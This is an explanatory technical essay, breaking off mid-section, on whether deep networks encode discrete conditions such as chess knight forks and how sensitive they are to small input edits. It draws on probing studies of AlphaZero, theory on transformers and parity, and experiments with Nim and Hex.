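# Whether deep networks represent discrete structure, and how sensitive they are to small input changes

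## What discrete structure means, with a chess example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Its operations, such as multiplying, adding and clipping at zero, are mostly gradual. But many tasks depend on discrete structure, meaning a condition on the input that either holds or does not, such as whether a bracket in a computer program has a partner or whether a chess king is in check. Researchers want to know whether trained networks represent such conditions internally, and whether their outputs change when a small edit to the input matters and stay the same when it does not. Most of the evidence comes from chess, Go and Othello, because researchers can check the right answer in those games.

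### One position and two edits

White is to move in this position. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's. K is the king and N is the knight. Each square's name is its column letter followed by its row number.

```
8  q . . . k . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . N . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
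```

White plays Nc7+, moving the knight to c7 with check. The knight now attacks both the king on e8 and the queen on a8, a fork. Black cannot capture the knight, so the king has to move, and the knight takes the queen. The black king may later trap the knight in the corner, but White still wins with three pawns against a bare king.

If the queen is on b8 instead of a8, a knight on c7 no longer attacks it, and Nc7+ loses the knight because the queen can capture it. White needs a different move, such as Nc3, which moves the knight out of the queen's reach and guards b1 against mate. This is an answer-changing edit, meaning a small change to the input that makes a different answer correct.

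If the queen is back on a8 and the h-pawn is on h3 instead of h2, Nc7+ still wins the queen. With the pawn on h2, White's own pawns shut in the king and Black threatens mate with Qa1, whereas with the pawn on h3 the king can escape to h2. But White moves first and wins the queen, so Black never gets to play Qa1 in either position. Whether an edit preserves the answer depends on the question, and moving the pawn is an answer-preserving edit when the question is which move White should play.

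### The board as 768 numbers

Networks usually receive a chess position as a list of zeros and ones. The list has one entry for each pairing of the 12 kinds of piece (six white, six black) with the 64 squares, which makes 768 entries. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, describes this as the straightforward encoding. The position above has seven ones and 761 zeros. Moving the queen from a8 to b8 turns one entry off and another on, and so does moving the pawn from h2 to h3. In both cases, the new list is a straight-line distance of √2 from the original, even though only the queen's move matters.

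Written over these entries, the condition looks like a product:

fork on c7 = x(N, b5) · x(k, e8) · x(q, a8) · safe(c7)

Here x(N, b5) is the entry for a white knight on b5, and so on, and safe(c7) is 1 when no black piece can capture on c7. If any factor is zero, the whole is zero. The queen's step to b8 knocks out two of the factors. The h-pawn appears nowhere. Compare a material count, which is a sum: nine points for a queen, three for a knight, one for each pawn. All three boards have the same total. A function that only adds up separate contributions from the entries has to give the queen's step the same worth wherever the knight stands, and a fork is precisely a case where that worth depends on the knight. (Mathematicians count the single-entry changes that flip a function's output and call the count its sensitivity.)

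Real chess networks receive more than 768 entries, because the placement of the pieces is not the whole state of a game. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) lists the rest of the state as the side to move, castling rights, the possibility of an en passant capture, and the counts needed for the draw rules. The side to move matters in the position above, where Qa1 would be mate if it were Black's turn. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, takes a stack of 8-by-8 grids as input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) counts 21 grids for a single position and 119 when the input includes the last eight positions. A more recent design, in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), has grids for the origin and destination of each of the last eight moves, and one grid that is all ones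 when each side has exactly one bishop and the two stand on opposite colours. That last grid is a piece of discrete structure that the programmers worked out in advance. AlphaZero's input has no such grid for forks, so if its network represents forks anywhere, it has to compute them.

The edits still change equal numbers of entries in larger encodings. The networks of Monroe and colleagues take the current position and seven earlier ones, filling in any that are missing by repeating the earliest available. A composed position like this one has no earlier positions, so it is repeated throughout, and each edit changes sixteen entries instead of two. The Stockfish encoding that Klein describes pairs every piece with the position of a king and has 81,920 entries, of which each edit changes four.

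### What happens between input and move

A network transforms its input in stages called layers, and the numbers it computes at a layer for a given input are its activations. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 such stages, with 16,384 activations at the end of each. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations, often as a direction in the space of all possible activations. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activations lie along that direction.

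Most recent work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which in a language model are pieces of words and in the networks of Monroe and colleagues are the 64 squares. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, write the update as

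h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention step has added its part. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small network in its own right, works on each token separately. For the fork this division of labour matters, since the facts about a8, b5 and e8 start out on three different squares and only attention can bring them together.

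The network ends in a policy head, which gives a probability for each move, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. Monroe and colleagues build the policy head as a 64-by-64 table of starting squares against destination squares, so Nc7+ has its own cell, b5 to c7. One can read that cell for the original board and for each edited board.

A full chess program adds search, which plays out moves and replies and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. A program with search that tries Nc7+ on the board with the queen on b8 finds Qxc7 one move later, regardless of what its network encodes. It is therefore more informative to test the network alone, in a single pass. Networks play well enough without search to make this worthwhile. Monroe and colleagues had a 191-million-parameter network play its top-ranked move without any search, and it solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess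 puzzles. Using future moves within that single pass is usually called look-ahead.

### Two questions about the network

We can use the three boards to ask whether the network encodes whether the fork is there, and whether its output responds to the right edits. The probability it gives Nc7+ should drop sharply when the queen moves to b8 and stay about the same when the pawn moves to h3.

In one sense the fork is already in the 768 entries, and McGrath and colleagues point out that no layer can add information that the input lacks. But layers can make information easy to extract. An encrypted photograph contains all the information in the original, but nobody can see the picture without decrypting it. It is therefore more useful to say that a network encodes the fork if some simple readout can recover it from the activations.

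A model can respond wrongly to an edit by changing its output when the correct answer stays the same, or by keeping its output when the correct answer changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both errors for image classifiers, within a limit on the size of the edit. In one of its examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers that are too invariant still label it a 3. A distance between inputs is aligned with the truth if inputs with the same answer are always closer together than inputs with different answers. The paper proves that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task itself. Counting changed entries doesn't give an aligned distance, because our two chess edits change the same number of entries.

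Tests need both kinds of edit, because a useless network can pass either kind alone. A network that always plays Nc7+ passes the pawn edit, and one that changes its move whenever the board changes passes the queen edit.

Three methods recur in the experiments. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as the presence of a fork, from a network's activations. Ablation means removing one component's output and measuring what changes. Activation patching means replacing activations from one input with those from another. For example, we can copy activations from the a8 board into a run on the b8 board and measure whether the output shifts towards Nc7+.

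### Why a yes to one does not settle the other

Even if a probe recovers the fork from a middle layer almost without error, later layers may never use that information. It may be left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues mention, or the probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany the fork. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between information being available in a representation and the network making causal use of it. A more powerful probe makes the problem worse because it may compute the fork itself, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes an early warning about this. For such reasons, Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structure that also affects the output when an experimenter manipulates it.

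A network's intermediate layers can favor different answers from one another and from its final output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reads move probabilities off a chess network layer by layer. In one puzzle, which involves a knight fork, the pawn move b4 leads with 47% after the earliest layer in the readout. Six layers later, b4 has almost no probability and a capture on a5 leads with 58%. The network eventually solves the puzzle.

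Even if the network handles both edits correctly, it may have nothing like a fork inside. It could be using the rule of thumb "a knight check on c7 is good unless something guards c7". Under this rule, the check is good on the original board, where c7 is unguarded, and bad when the queen is on b8. The pawn makes no difference. These answers are correct for all three boards, but the rule treats the queen only as a possible guard, never as a target.

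Moving the queen to b8 removed the knight's target and guarded c7 at the same time, so further boards are needed to show where the rule fails. With the queen on h4, c7 is unguarded and the queen is out of the knight's reach from there. Nc7+ is then a safe check that wins nothing, but following the rule would still mean playing it. With the queen on a6, the fork is back, since a6 is also a knight's move from c7. Each of these edits also changes two entries. McGrath and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a queen that cannot move without exposing its own king to check, so that changing one condition also changes others. In chess, an edit to the input almost never changes only one condition, so distinguishing the fork from similar patterns takes a family of edits or an intervention on the activations.

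### Why board games, and what they leave out

Chess has exact rules, so a short program can label millions of positions for almost any condition. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 such definitions, including ones for forks and pins. Engines far stronger than any human supply the best move, and complete tables of perfect play exist for positions with up to seven pieces, such as the one above. Researchers have therefore studied the fork itself, for instance in *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?*.

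Engines only approximate the truth, however. McGrath and colleagues concede that their choice of Stockfish as a yardstick is arbitrary, and that another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would score some positions differently. Many positions also have several good moves, so a changed output there isn't necessarily an error. The correct output also depends on what the network was trained to do. Maia-3, one of the networks in *Chessformer*, predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. Beginners often miss forks such as Nc7+, so if Maia-3 gives that move a low probability at a beginner's rating, it may be predicting beginners' moves accurately.

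Outside games, the labels themselves become uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues had no rule book for deciding when a 3 had become a 5, so they asked a group of people and accepted the change when more than 70% agreed on the new digit. Labels are even less certain in language. Barez and colleagues use the word "bank", which can mean a lender or the side of a river depending on the rest of the sentence. Changing another word in the sentence may switch the meaning or only make it doubtful, and there is no equivalent of a chess engine to determine which.

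## What theory says about sharp functions in neural networks

A simple argument seems to show that no network can exactly represent an either/or condition. Multiplying, adding and clipping at zero are continuous operations, so any network built from them is also continuous. This means that a small enough change to the input changes the output by as little as you like. But an either/or condition has no intermediate values, so it would follow that a network can only represent an approximate version with a gradual transition.

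Continuity only limits how much a function can change between inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Moving one chess piece always changes the input by a fixed distance, √2, so a continuous function can still give very different outputs for the positions before and after the move.

### A continuous unit that computes "and"

Take two inputs a and b, each of them 0 or 1, and a single unit of a network that computes

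max(0, a + b − 1)

If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. If only one of them is 1, the sum is 0, and if neither is, the sum is −1, which the clipping turns into 0. So the unit computes "a and b" exactly. At a = 1 and b = 0.5 it would output 0.5, the blur expected from the argument, but that input never occurs because a queen is either present or absent.

A unit can check more conditions by subtracting a larger number. For Nc7+ in the earlier example, a unit can add the entries for the knight, the king and the queen to safe(c7), which an earlier layer has to compute, then subtract 3 and clip. A layer can recognize such forks anywhere on the board with one unit for each of the 1,672 ways to place a knight, an enemy king and an enemy queen so that the knight attacks both. Each stage of the AlphaZero network in the previous section ends in about ten times that many activations.

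The same trick works for every function of zero-one inputs. For each input on which the function should be 1, add a unit that is 1 on that input and 0 on all the others. With n inputs this can take up to 2^n units, which is impractical when n is large, but it shows that continuity alone doesn't prevent a network from representing these functions.

What continuity does is tie the size of a jump to the size of the weights. The Lipschitz inequality puts a number on this:

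|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs, and K, the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest slope the function has anywhere. In a network of plain layers, clipping never increases a distance, so K is at most the product of the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. For an output to drop from 1 to 0 when the queen moves from a8 to b8, K must be at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. The four-condition unit above has a K of 2 with all its weights equal to 1, so a jump of this size doesn't require large weights.

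The inequality therefore mainly rules out sharp jumps in networks with very small weights. A large K allows a sharp jump but doesn't guarantee one, because the steepest slope may occur at values that no board produces. (A later section describes experiments that found sharp boundaries inside trained language models.) The inequality also limits only how much the scores change. If two moves have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the scores can still make a program that plays its top-ranked move switch from one to the other.

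### Counting the changes that matter

Since networks can represent any function of this kind, the more useful question is which ones training tends to find. Much of the work on it measures functions by their sensitivity, which for a function f at an input x of n bits is

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

The average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all 2^n inputs of length n.

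For four bits, parity is true when the number of ones is even. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 4 at all 16 inputs, and the average is 4. AND is true only when all four bits are 1. At 1111 every flip changes the answer, so the sensitivity there is 4. At each of the four inputs with a single zero, only flipping that zero changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 1. At the other 11 inputs no single flip changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 0. The average is (4 + 4 · 1 + 11 · 0) / 16 = 0.5.

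| Function of four bits | Lowest sensitivity | Highest sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Majority (more ones than zeros) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

A fork is a conjunction of conditions, so it behaves like the function in the bottom row. Its sensitivity is low on average but as high as possible where all the conditions hold. Averages can therefore hide the cases we care about. A function that always outputs 0 agrees with four-bit AND on 15 of the 16 inputs, and its average sensitivity of 0 is close to AND's. With ten conditions instead of four, AND's average sensitivity falls to about 0.02, so a network could match it almost perfectly without ever recognizing a fork.

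Averages over random bit strings also cover inputs very unlike chess positions. A random string of 768 zeros and ones would put about 384 pieces on the board. Flipping one entry adds or removes a piece, so moving a piece takes two flips. The theorems below are about plain bit strings, and they are relevant to forks only because of the kind of function a fork is.

### A lean towards insensitive functions

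In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read their input one symbol at a time and update a memory as they go. They first gave both kinds of network random weights and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions, meaning how often flipping a single input bit changed the output, mostly on strings of 20 bits. For a Boolean function picked at random, about half of all single-bit flips change the output. When the weights were drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, the transformers' sensitivity clustered near zero, far below that of the LSTMs. With the smaller random weights normally used to start training, both kinds had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

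They then trained both kinds on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until the networks fit every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but ended lower in the transformers. Random labels don't constrain the outputs on other strings, so this shows how each architecture fills in those outputs.

Another of their experiments is closer to the chess case, because a fork depends on a few entries out of many. The task was to compute the parity of 4 bits out of 40, and the networks had to discover which four from 30,000 examples. Transformers learned it, while LSTMs fit the training strings perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. When the task was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned it easily and transformers struggled. Up to length 20, both architectures could learn both tasks. Transformers can therefore learn some parity functions, but they have trouble when many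 bits matter at once.

Transformers also generalized when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. But Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get them to generalize with 5 relevant bits out of 100, and with only 1,000 examples they overfit even the 4-of-40 task. The researchers caution that the bias towards low sensitivity doesn't directly explain the transformers' success on functions that depend on only a few bits. They also report two results that go against their hypothesis. On two sentiment datasets, trained transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, and on variable-length versions of the tasks the two architectures performed about equally.

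### Why parity is hard to reach

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives a mathematical account of why transformers have trouble with parity. The account covers transformer encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, with a single output at the last position.

Attention takes a weighted average over all n positions. If the network's weights stay bounded and nothing rescales the activations, each position contributes roughly 1/n to the average, so flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by order 1/n. This is another Lipschitz bound, and it gets tighter as the string gets longer, but parity requires the output to change completely whenever a bit is flipped.

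Taken alone, this bound proves too much. It suggests that transformers should also struggle to report the first bit of a long string, which they learn well. One way around the bound is layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers include:

LayerNorm(y) = (y − mean(y)) / √(σ²(y) + ε)

Here σ²(y) is the variance of the numbers in the vector y, and ε is zero or a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the numbers in y are almost equal, the divisor is almost zero, and the step magnifies small differences enormously. Hahn and Rofin take the largest magnification in each layer, multiply across layers, and call the product the blowup. They prove that

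C · E[Blowup²] ≥ as_n(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

where C depends on the size of the weights, E is the average over inputs, as_n(f) is the average sensitivity at length n, and H is the number of attention heads. For parity as_n(f) = n, so the main term on the right is about 5 for 100 bits and about 33 for 10,000. Either the weights or the blowup must keep growing with the length. For majority, whose average sensitivity grows only like √n, the term doesn't grow, and for an AND it shrinks towards zero.

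A large blowup requires the activations to be nearly equal just before the rescaling, and a small random change to the weights usually destroys that near-equality. Hahn and Rofin measure this effect with sharpness, the average squared change in the output when every weight moves slightly, in a random direction of fixed total length. For a network with outputs of +1 and −1 that is wide compared with its depth, they prove that the sharpness on very long inputs has a lower bound of as_n(f)/n, minus a term that vanishes as the width grows. The bound holds however small the change to the weights is. For parity, as_n(f)/n is 1, so on long enough strings even a tiny change to the weights produces an average squared change in the output of about 1 or more, and 1 is also the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string.

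The argument connecting this theorem to training is not a proof. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights a little at a time and tends to settle where the error stays low if the weights change slightly, so a solution that any small adjustment ruins is hard to find. But the theorem describes how the error depends on the weights, and Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that it doesn't describe how the weights change during training.

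They tested the theory by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length, and the results agreed with it. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length, while for majority and the first bit it stayed orders of magnitude lower. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose steeply just as the error fell to zero. The success of these runs doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts that difficulty grows with length but doesn't give a length at which training must fail.

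Parity is hard for transformers to learn, even though it has a short description in terms of majorities and comparisons of position, which they learn easily. A string has an odd number of ones exactly when, for most of the ones, more than half of all the ones appear at or before that position. This description puts one majority inside another, but each majority has an average sensitivity of about √n, and nesting them multiplies these sensitivities to give n.

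Sensitivity also connects to a preference for what mathematicians call low degree, which Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues had proposed earlier. Write true as +1 and false as −1. Every function of such bits is then a weighted sum of products of them, and its average sensitivity is the sum, over all the products, of the squared weight times the number of bits in the product. Parity is a single product of all the bits. A four-bit AND spreads over all sixteen possible products, and the best fit that only adds up separate bits is

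−7/8 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/8

When all four conditions hold, the additive fit equals −3/8, so it has the wrong sign on the one input where the answer is yes. It has the right sign on the other 15. Adding the products of pairs of bits raises the value on that input to +3/8 and gives the right sign on all 16. So a network with a mild bias toward low degree can still recognize forks, while a strong bias could make it miss every fork with little effect on its average error.

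Intermediate steps remove the difficulty with parity. If the network writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one more bit, so its sensitivity stays small at any length. Hahn and Rofin prove this for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass over the string. In their experiment with parity, the sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. A recurrent network can carry the running parity in its memory, which is probably why LSTMs did well on the 40-bit task.

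### A stronger theorem and its counterexample

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) looks at how sensitivity is distributed across inputs instead of its average. In particular, it counts the inputs with zero sensitivity, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Four-bit AND has 11 of these. Parity and FIRST, the paper's name for the function that returns the first bit, have none.

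Their main theorem sets ε to zero in the layer normalization and draws the weights at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, the resulting network has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the width of the network and L is the number of layers. A function without such inputs is therefore out of reach for almost every setting of the weights, once the strings are long enough. (The theorem requires a network to give its yes and no answers with a fixed margin between them, so that a vanishing difference in scores doesn't count as recognition.) This covers parity, parity of a few chosen bits, and FIRST. Majority escapes because it has exponentially many inputs of sensitivity zero. A conjunction of two or more conditions escapes as well: wherever two of the conditions fail, no single flip can make it true.

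When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 100 bits, every model learned FIRST perfectly. Every model also learned majority, but the models trained on parity failed. The FIRST result is awkward for the theorem, which groups FIRST with parity. Average sensitivity fits these results better, since it is 1 for FIRST and 100 for parity.

Kövér and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the theorem's "sufficiently large" condition. Hahn and Rofin mention LLaMA 7B, a language model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. For a network of that shape, the theorem implies that about N^59 inputs of length N have sensitivity zero. But there are only 2^N inputs of that length, and 2^N doesn't overtake N^59 until N is above 500. The theorem therefore can't apply to shorter inputs, and it may need far longer ones.

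A companion result is that when ε is greater than zero, a transformer can't recognize any function with a fixed margin on long enough inputs, except functions that give every string the same answer. The experiments used a small positive ε, and the models still learned two functions that this result excludes on long enough inputs. So these theorems are poor guides to what happens at a given length. Chess networks like those described earlier always take 64 squares as input, so they never approach the limit. The contrast between easy and hard functions still carries over. A fork-like conjunction is relatively easy by either measure, and this theory gives no reason to expect transformers to miss it.

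### Nim, a game that turns on parity

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winner under perfect play depends on the nim-sum. To find it, write each heap in binary and check whether each column contains an even number of ones. With heaps of 1, 2 and 3:

```
1 = 0 1
2 = 1 0
3 = 1 1
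```

Both columns contain two ones, so the nim-sum is zero and the player to move loses. Any change to a single heap makes at least one column odd, so the position becomes a win for whoever moves next. From a winning position, only some changes reverse the result, because they have to make every column even again.

Each column is a parity problem, which makes it harder to learn. If one heap is hidden, the others may give no information about who is winning, whereas half a chessboard usually gives at least a hint.

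Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim through self-play. Its network was an LSTM with a policy head and a value head, and the program searched 50 to 100 lines per move. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger games added heaps of 11 and 13. Because the nim-sum gives the right answer for every position, Zhou and Riis could check the outputs of both heads exactly.

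| Heaps | Possible positions | Share that are wins for the player to move | Value accuracy | Policy compared with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | about 90% | clearly better |
| 6 | 46,080 | 92.5% | over 60% | smaller advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | 93.6% | about 50% | nearly the same |

Zhou and Riis read the value figures as a decline from good evaluation to guessing. The third column, which follows from the rules, complicates that reading. Exactly 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that always predicted a win would also score 90%. Their network correctly gave some moves very low values, so it wasn't doing that, but its 90% score is no evidence that it had learned the nim-sum. If the samples of 10,000 positions in the larger games were uniform, always predicting a win would have scored much higher than the network did.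 Self-play wouldn't have trained the network to do that, because roughly half the positions in any game belong to the player who goes on to lose. The decline in the policy is easier to interpret and supports their conclusion better.

Search corrected some of the errors. In a six-heap position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take all ten counters from the last heap. The policy's four most probable moves all lost, but the winning move had 54% of the search's visits after 65,536 simulations and 99% after about 4.2 million. In a five-heap position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the right move is to take seven from the heap of nine, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight. The value head correctly gave that move a very low value, yet the winning move had received only about nine visits after 4.2 million simulations. At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy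 was almost uniform and the value head gave nearly every move a value close to zero. Taking seven from the heap of eleven or eleven from the heap of thirteen wins, but neither move ever received 2% of the visits.

To test whether the network was the problem, Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments with five heaps. In one, they replaced only the network, using lookup tables instead. The policy table reached 80% accuracy, about twice the network's. The value table also reached about 80%, but that is no better than the network, so this comparison supports their explanation only for the policy. In the other experiment, they gave each player separate heaps, so that parity no longer mattered, and the network found the best strategy within ten rounds of training. But the best strategy in that game is always to take one counter from any of your own heaps, which is far easier to learn than Nim for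 reasons besides parity.

The choice of an LSTM makes the failure harder to explain. Hahn and Rofin's theorems are about transformers, and Bhattamishra and colleagues found that LSTMs learn 40-bit parity easily. An LSTM could keep a running nim-sum in its memory, just as it keeps a running parity. However, the LSTMs in that study were trained on correct labels, while a program that learns from its own games starts with labels that are often wrong. Zhou and Riis had earlier found that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce parity learning to guessing. The Nim network also received each heap as a row of ones, so it had to work out the binary digits before it could compute any parity. These differences may explain the failure better than the difficulty of parity itself.

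Zhou and Riis don't claim that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim, and they didn't try a wide range of architectures or settings. They suggest using networks that ignore the order of the heaps, since the order doesn't affect who wins. They also mention PonderNet, a network that varies how many computation steps it uses on each input. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on parity but didn't generalize to strings longer than those it was trained on.

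Zhou and Riis also looked for the same weakness in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, using a composed endgame that imitates Nim. On one side of the board, whoever has to move loses. On the other, pawn moves act like taking one or two counters from heaps of three and two. White wins by moving a pawn from c3 to c4, which leaves two equal heaps. The policy head gave this move a probability of 20.7% and gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move. The value head correctly rated the winning move, giving White a 90.3% chance of winning after it, and search corrected the choice after a few positions. This is only one position, and only the policy head was wrong. The policy head also rated the wrong move higher in two of their other examples, a forced mate in two and a forced mate in five, but they don't attribute either error to parity.

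## Probing chess and Hex networks for tactical concepts

Theory doesn't rule out a network that recognizes forks, but it takes experiments to find out whether training produces one. Researchers usually start by training a probe on the network's activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted probes for about 200 chess concepts to AlphaZero's network, and later studies of game-playing networks have followed their design.

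### How to probe for a fork

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, whose hand-written evaluation has separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. They wrote the other 116 themselves. Their knight fork concept is true when a knight attacks two pieces of higher value (rook, queen or king) and isn't pinned to its own king.

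This definition covers only forks already on the board. In the opening example, White still has to play Nc7+ to create one, so the concept is false on all three boards and becomes true on the first board after Nc7+. The definition also ignores whether the opponent can capture the knight. The side to move can't have a knight attacking the enemy king, because the opponent would have had to deal with the check. Forks by the side to move are therefore always against rooks and queens, and forks of a king always belong to the side that has just moved.

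Another of their concepts is the mate threat, which is present when the opponent could give mate immediately if the side to move passed. Moving the h-pawn to h3 in the opening example removes such a threat, so the output of a good mate-threat probe should change with that edit, even though White's best move stays the same.

For yes-or-no concepts, the probe is

g(z) = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

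Here z is the list of 16,384 activations at the end of one block of the network, w has one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · (sum of the absolute weights)

where c is 1 if the concept is true and 0 if it is false. The second term penalizes large weights and drives most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. For graded concepts such as king safety, the probe leaves out σ.

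The positions came from 100,000 games in a database of human play. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates, fitted each probe on between about 50,000 and 100,000 positions, and tested it on 30,000 others. They fitted a separate probe for every concept at every block, and repeated this on copies of the network saved throughout training. The score for a yes-or-no concept is

s = 2 · (share of correct answers) − 1

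which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. For graded concepts they use r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for.

### What a high score has to beat

If forks occurred in, say, 2% of positions, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time without detecting any. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by using equal numbers of positions with and without each yes-or-no concept, so that such a probe scores zero.

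Balancing hides how often a probe would raise false alarms in ordinary play. A probe that is right on 95% of forks and 95% of non-forks has s = 0.9. In 10,000 ordinary positions, 2% of which contain forks, it detects 190 of the 200 forks but also reports 490 that aren't there, so nearly three quarters of its positive answers are wrong.

The next comparison is with a probe fitted directly to the raw board. Such a probe can only add up separate contributions from the entries, and for forks this isn't enough. Put the black king on e8, and consider a white knight on c7 or f6 and a black queen on a8 or h7:

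| | Queen on a8 | Queen on h7 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight on c7 | fork | no fork |
| Knight on f6 | no fork | fork |

Together, the two forks contain each knight square and each queen square once, and so do the two non-forks. Any set of weights therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so the probe can't put both forks above its threshold and both non-forks below it. If a linear probe detects forks much better from the activations than from the input, the network must have combined the input entries in a way the probe could not.

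The comparison is less clear for other concepts, such as the difference in material. This is a sum over the board entries, weighted positively for one side and negatively for the other, so an unrestricted linear probe could read it from the raw board. But McGrath and colleagues found that their probe could predict it only from a trained network. They attribute this to the penalty on weights, which keeps the probe from using enough of the entries. A better score from the activations can therefore mean that the network has gathered scattered information into fewer numbers, without having computed any either/or condition.

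Even a network with random weights adds and clips its input entries in arbitrary ways, and a few of its thousands of activations may happen to respond to useful combinations. McGrath and colleagues therefore also probed the network before training. Only the improvement over the untrained network's score is due to learning.

They also fitted probes to random numbers, and these probes scored zero everywhere. Since each position's random number is unrelated to the others, no probe could predict it for new positions. This control can detect a fault in the procedure, such as test positions leaking into the training set, but not a probe that computes the concept on its own.

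### What the probes read from AlphaZero

Many tactical concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from the raw board or the untrained network. McGrath and colleagues highlight the high accuracy of probes for mate threats and for whether a player can capture a queen. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks. For a few concepts, mostly about pawns, accuracy stayed near zero throughout. Simple piece counts were easy to read everywhere, including from the raw board. A second training run gave similar results.

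The results for forks and most pins appear only as plots in the supplement, without accuracy figures, and the text doesn't discuss forks. The 2022 journal version includes a pinned pawn among its eight main plots. This is the founding study of chess concepts in a neural network, but it offers only general support for the claim that AlphaZero's network encodes forks.

For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. The network's opening play changed at around the same time. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the value head's output from a few of Stockfish's terms. Material had a detectable weight from about 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only at around 32,000.

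Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the researchers, looked at games between networks from different stages of training and thought that tactical skill came before positional skill. To test this, the team had the networks play from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. The network trained for 64,000 steps outperformed the one trained for 32,000 by an estimated 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, and the 22-point difference is a small basis for the claim.

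Within the trained network, the scores for many concepts rose over about the first ten blocks and then levelled off. This is partly because information travels at most two squares per block. Each block contains two convolutions, and in each convolution a square receives information only from itself and its immediate neighbours. A knight is never more than two rows or columns from a piece it attacks, so one block is enough to combine information about the knight and the pieces it forks, whereas combining the information for a pin by a bishop on the far side of the board takes several blocks.

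Probe accuracy for the mate threat kept rising through the network, while accuracy for Stockfish's threats term peaked early and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks either discard the information after using it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

### Encoding and use in Hex

A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examines both what information an AlphaZero-style Hex program encodes and whether the program uses it. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to connect their own two opposite edges of the board. The program played on a 9-by-9 board, and its network had eight plain layers of 512 units and no built-in information about which cells are neighbours.

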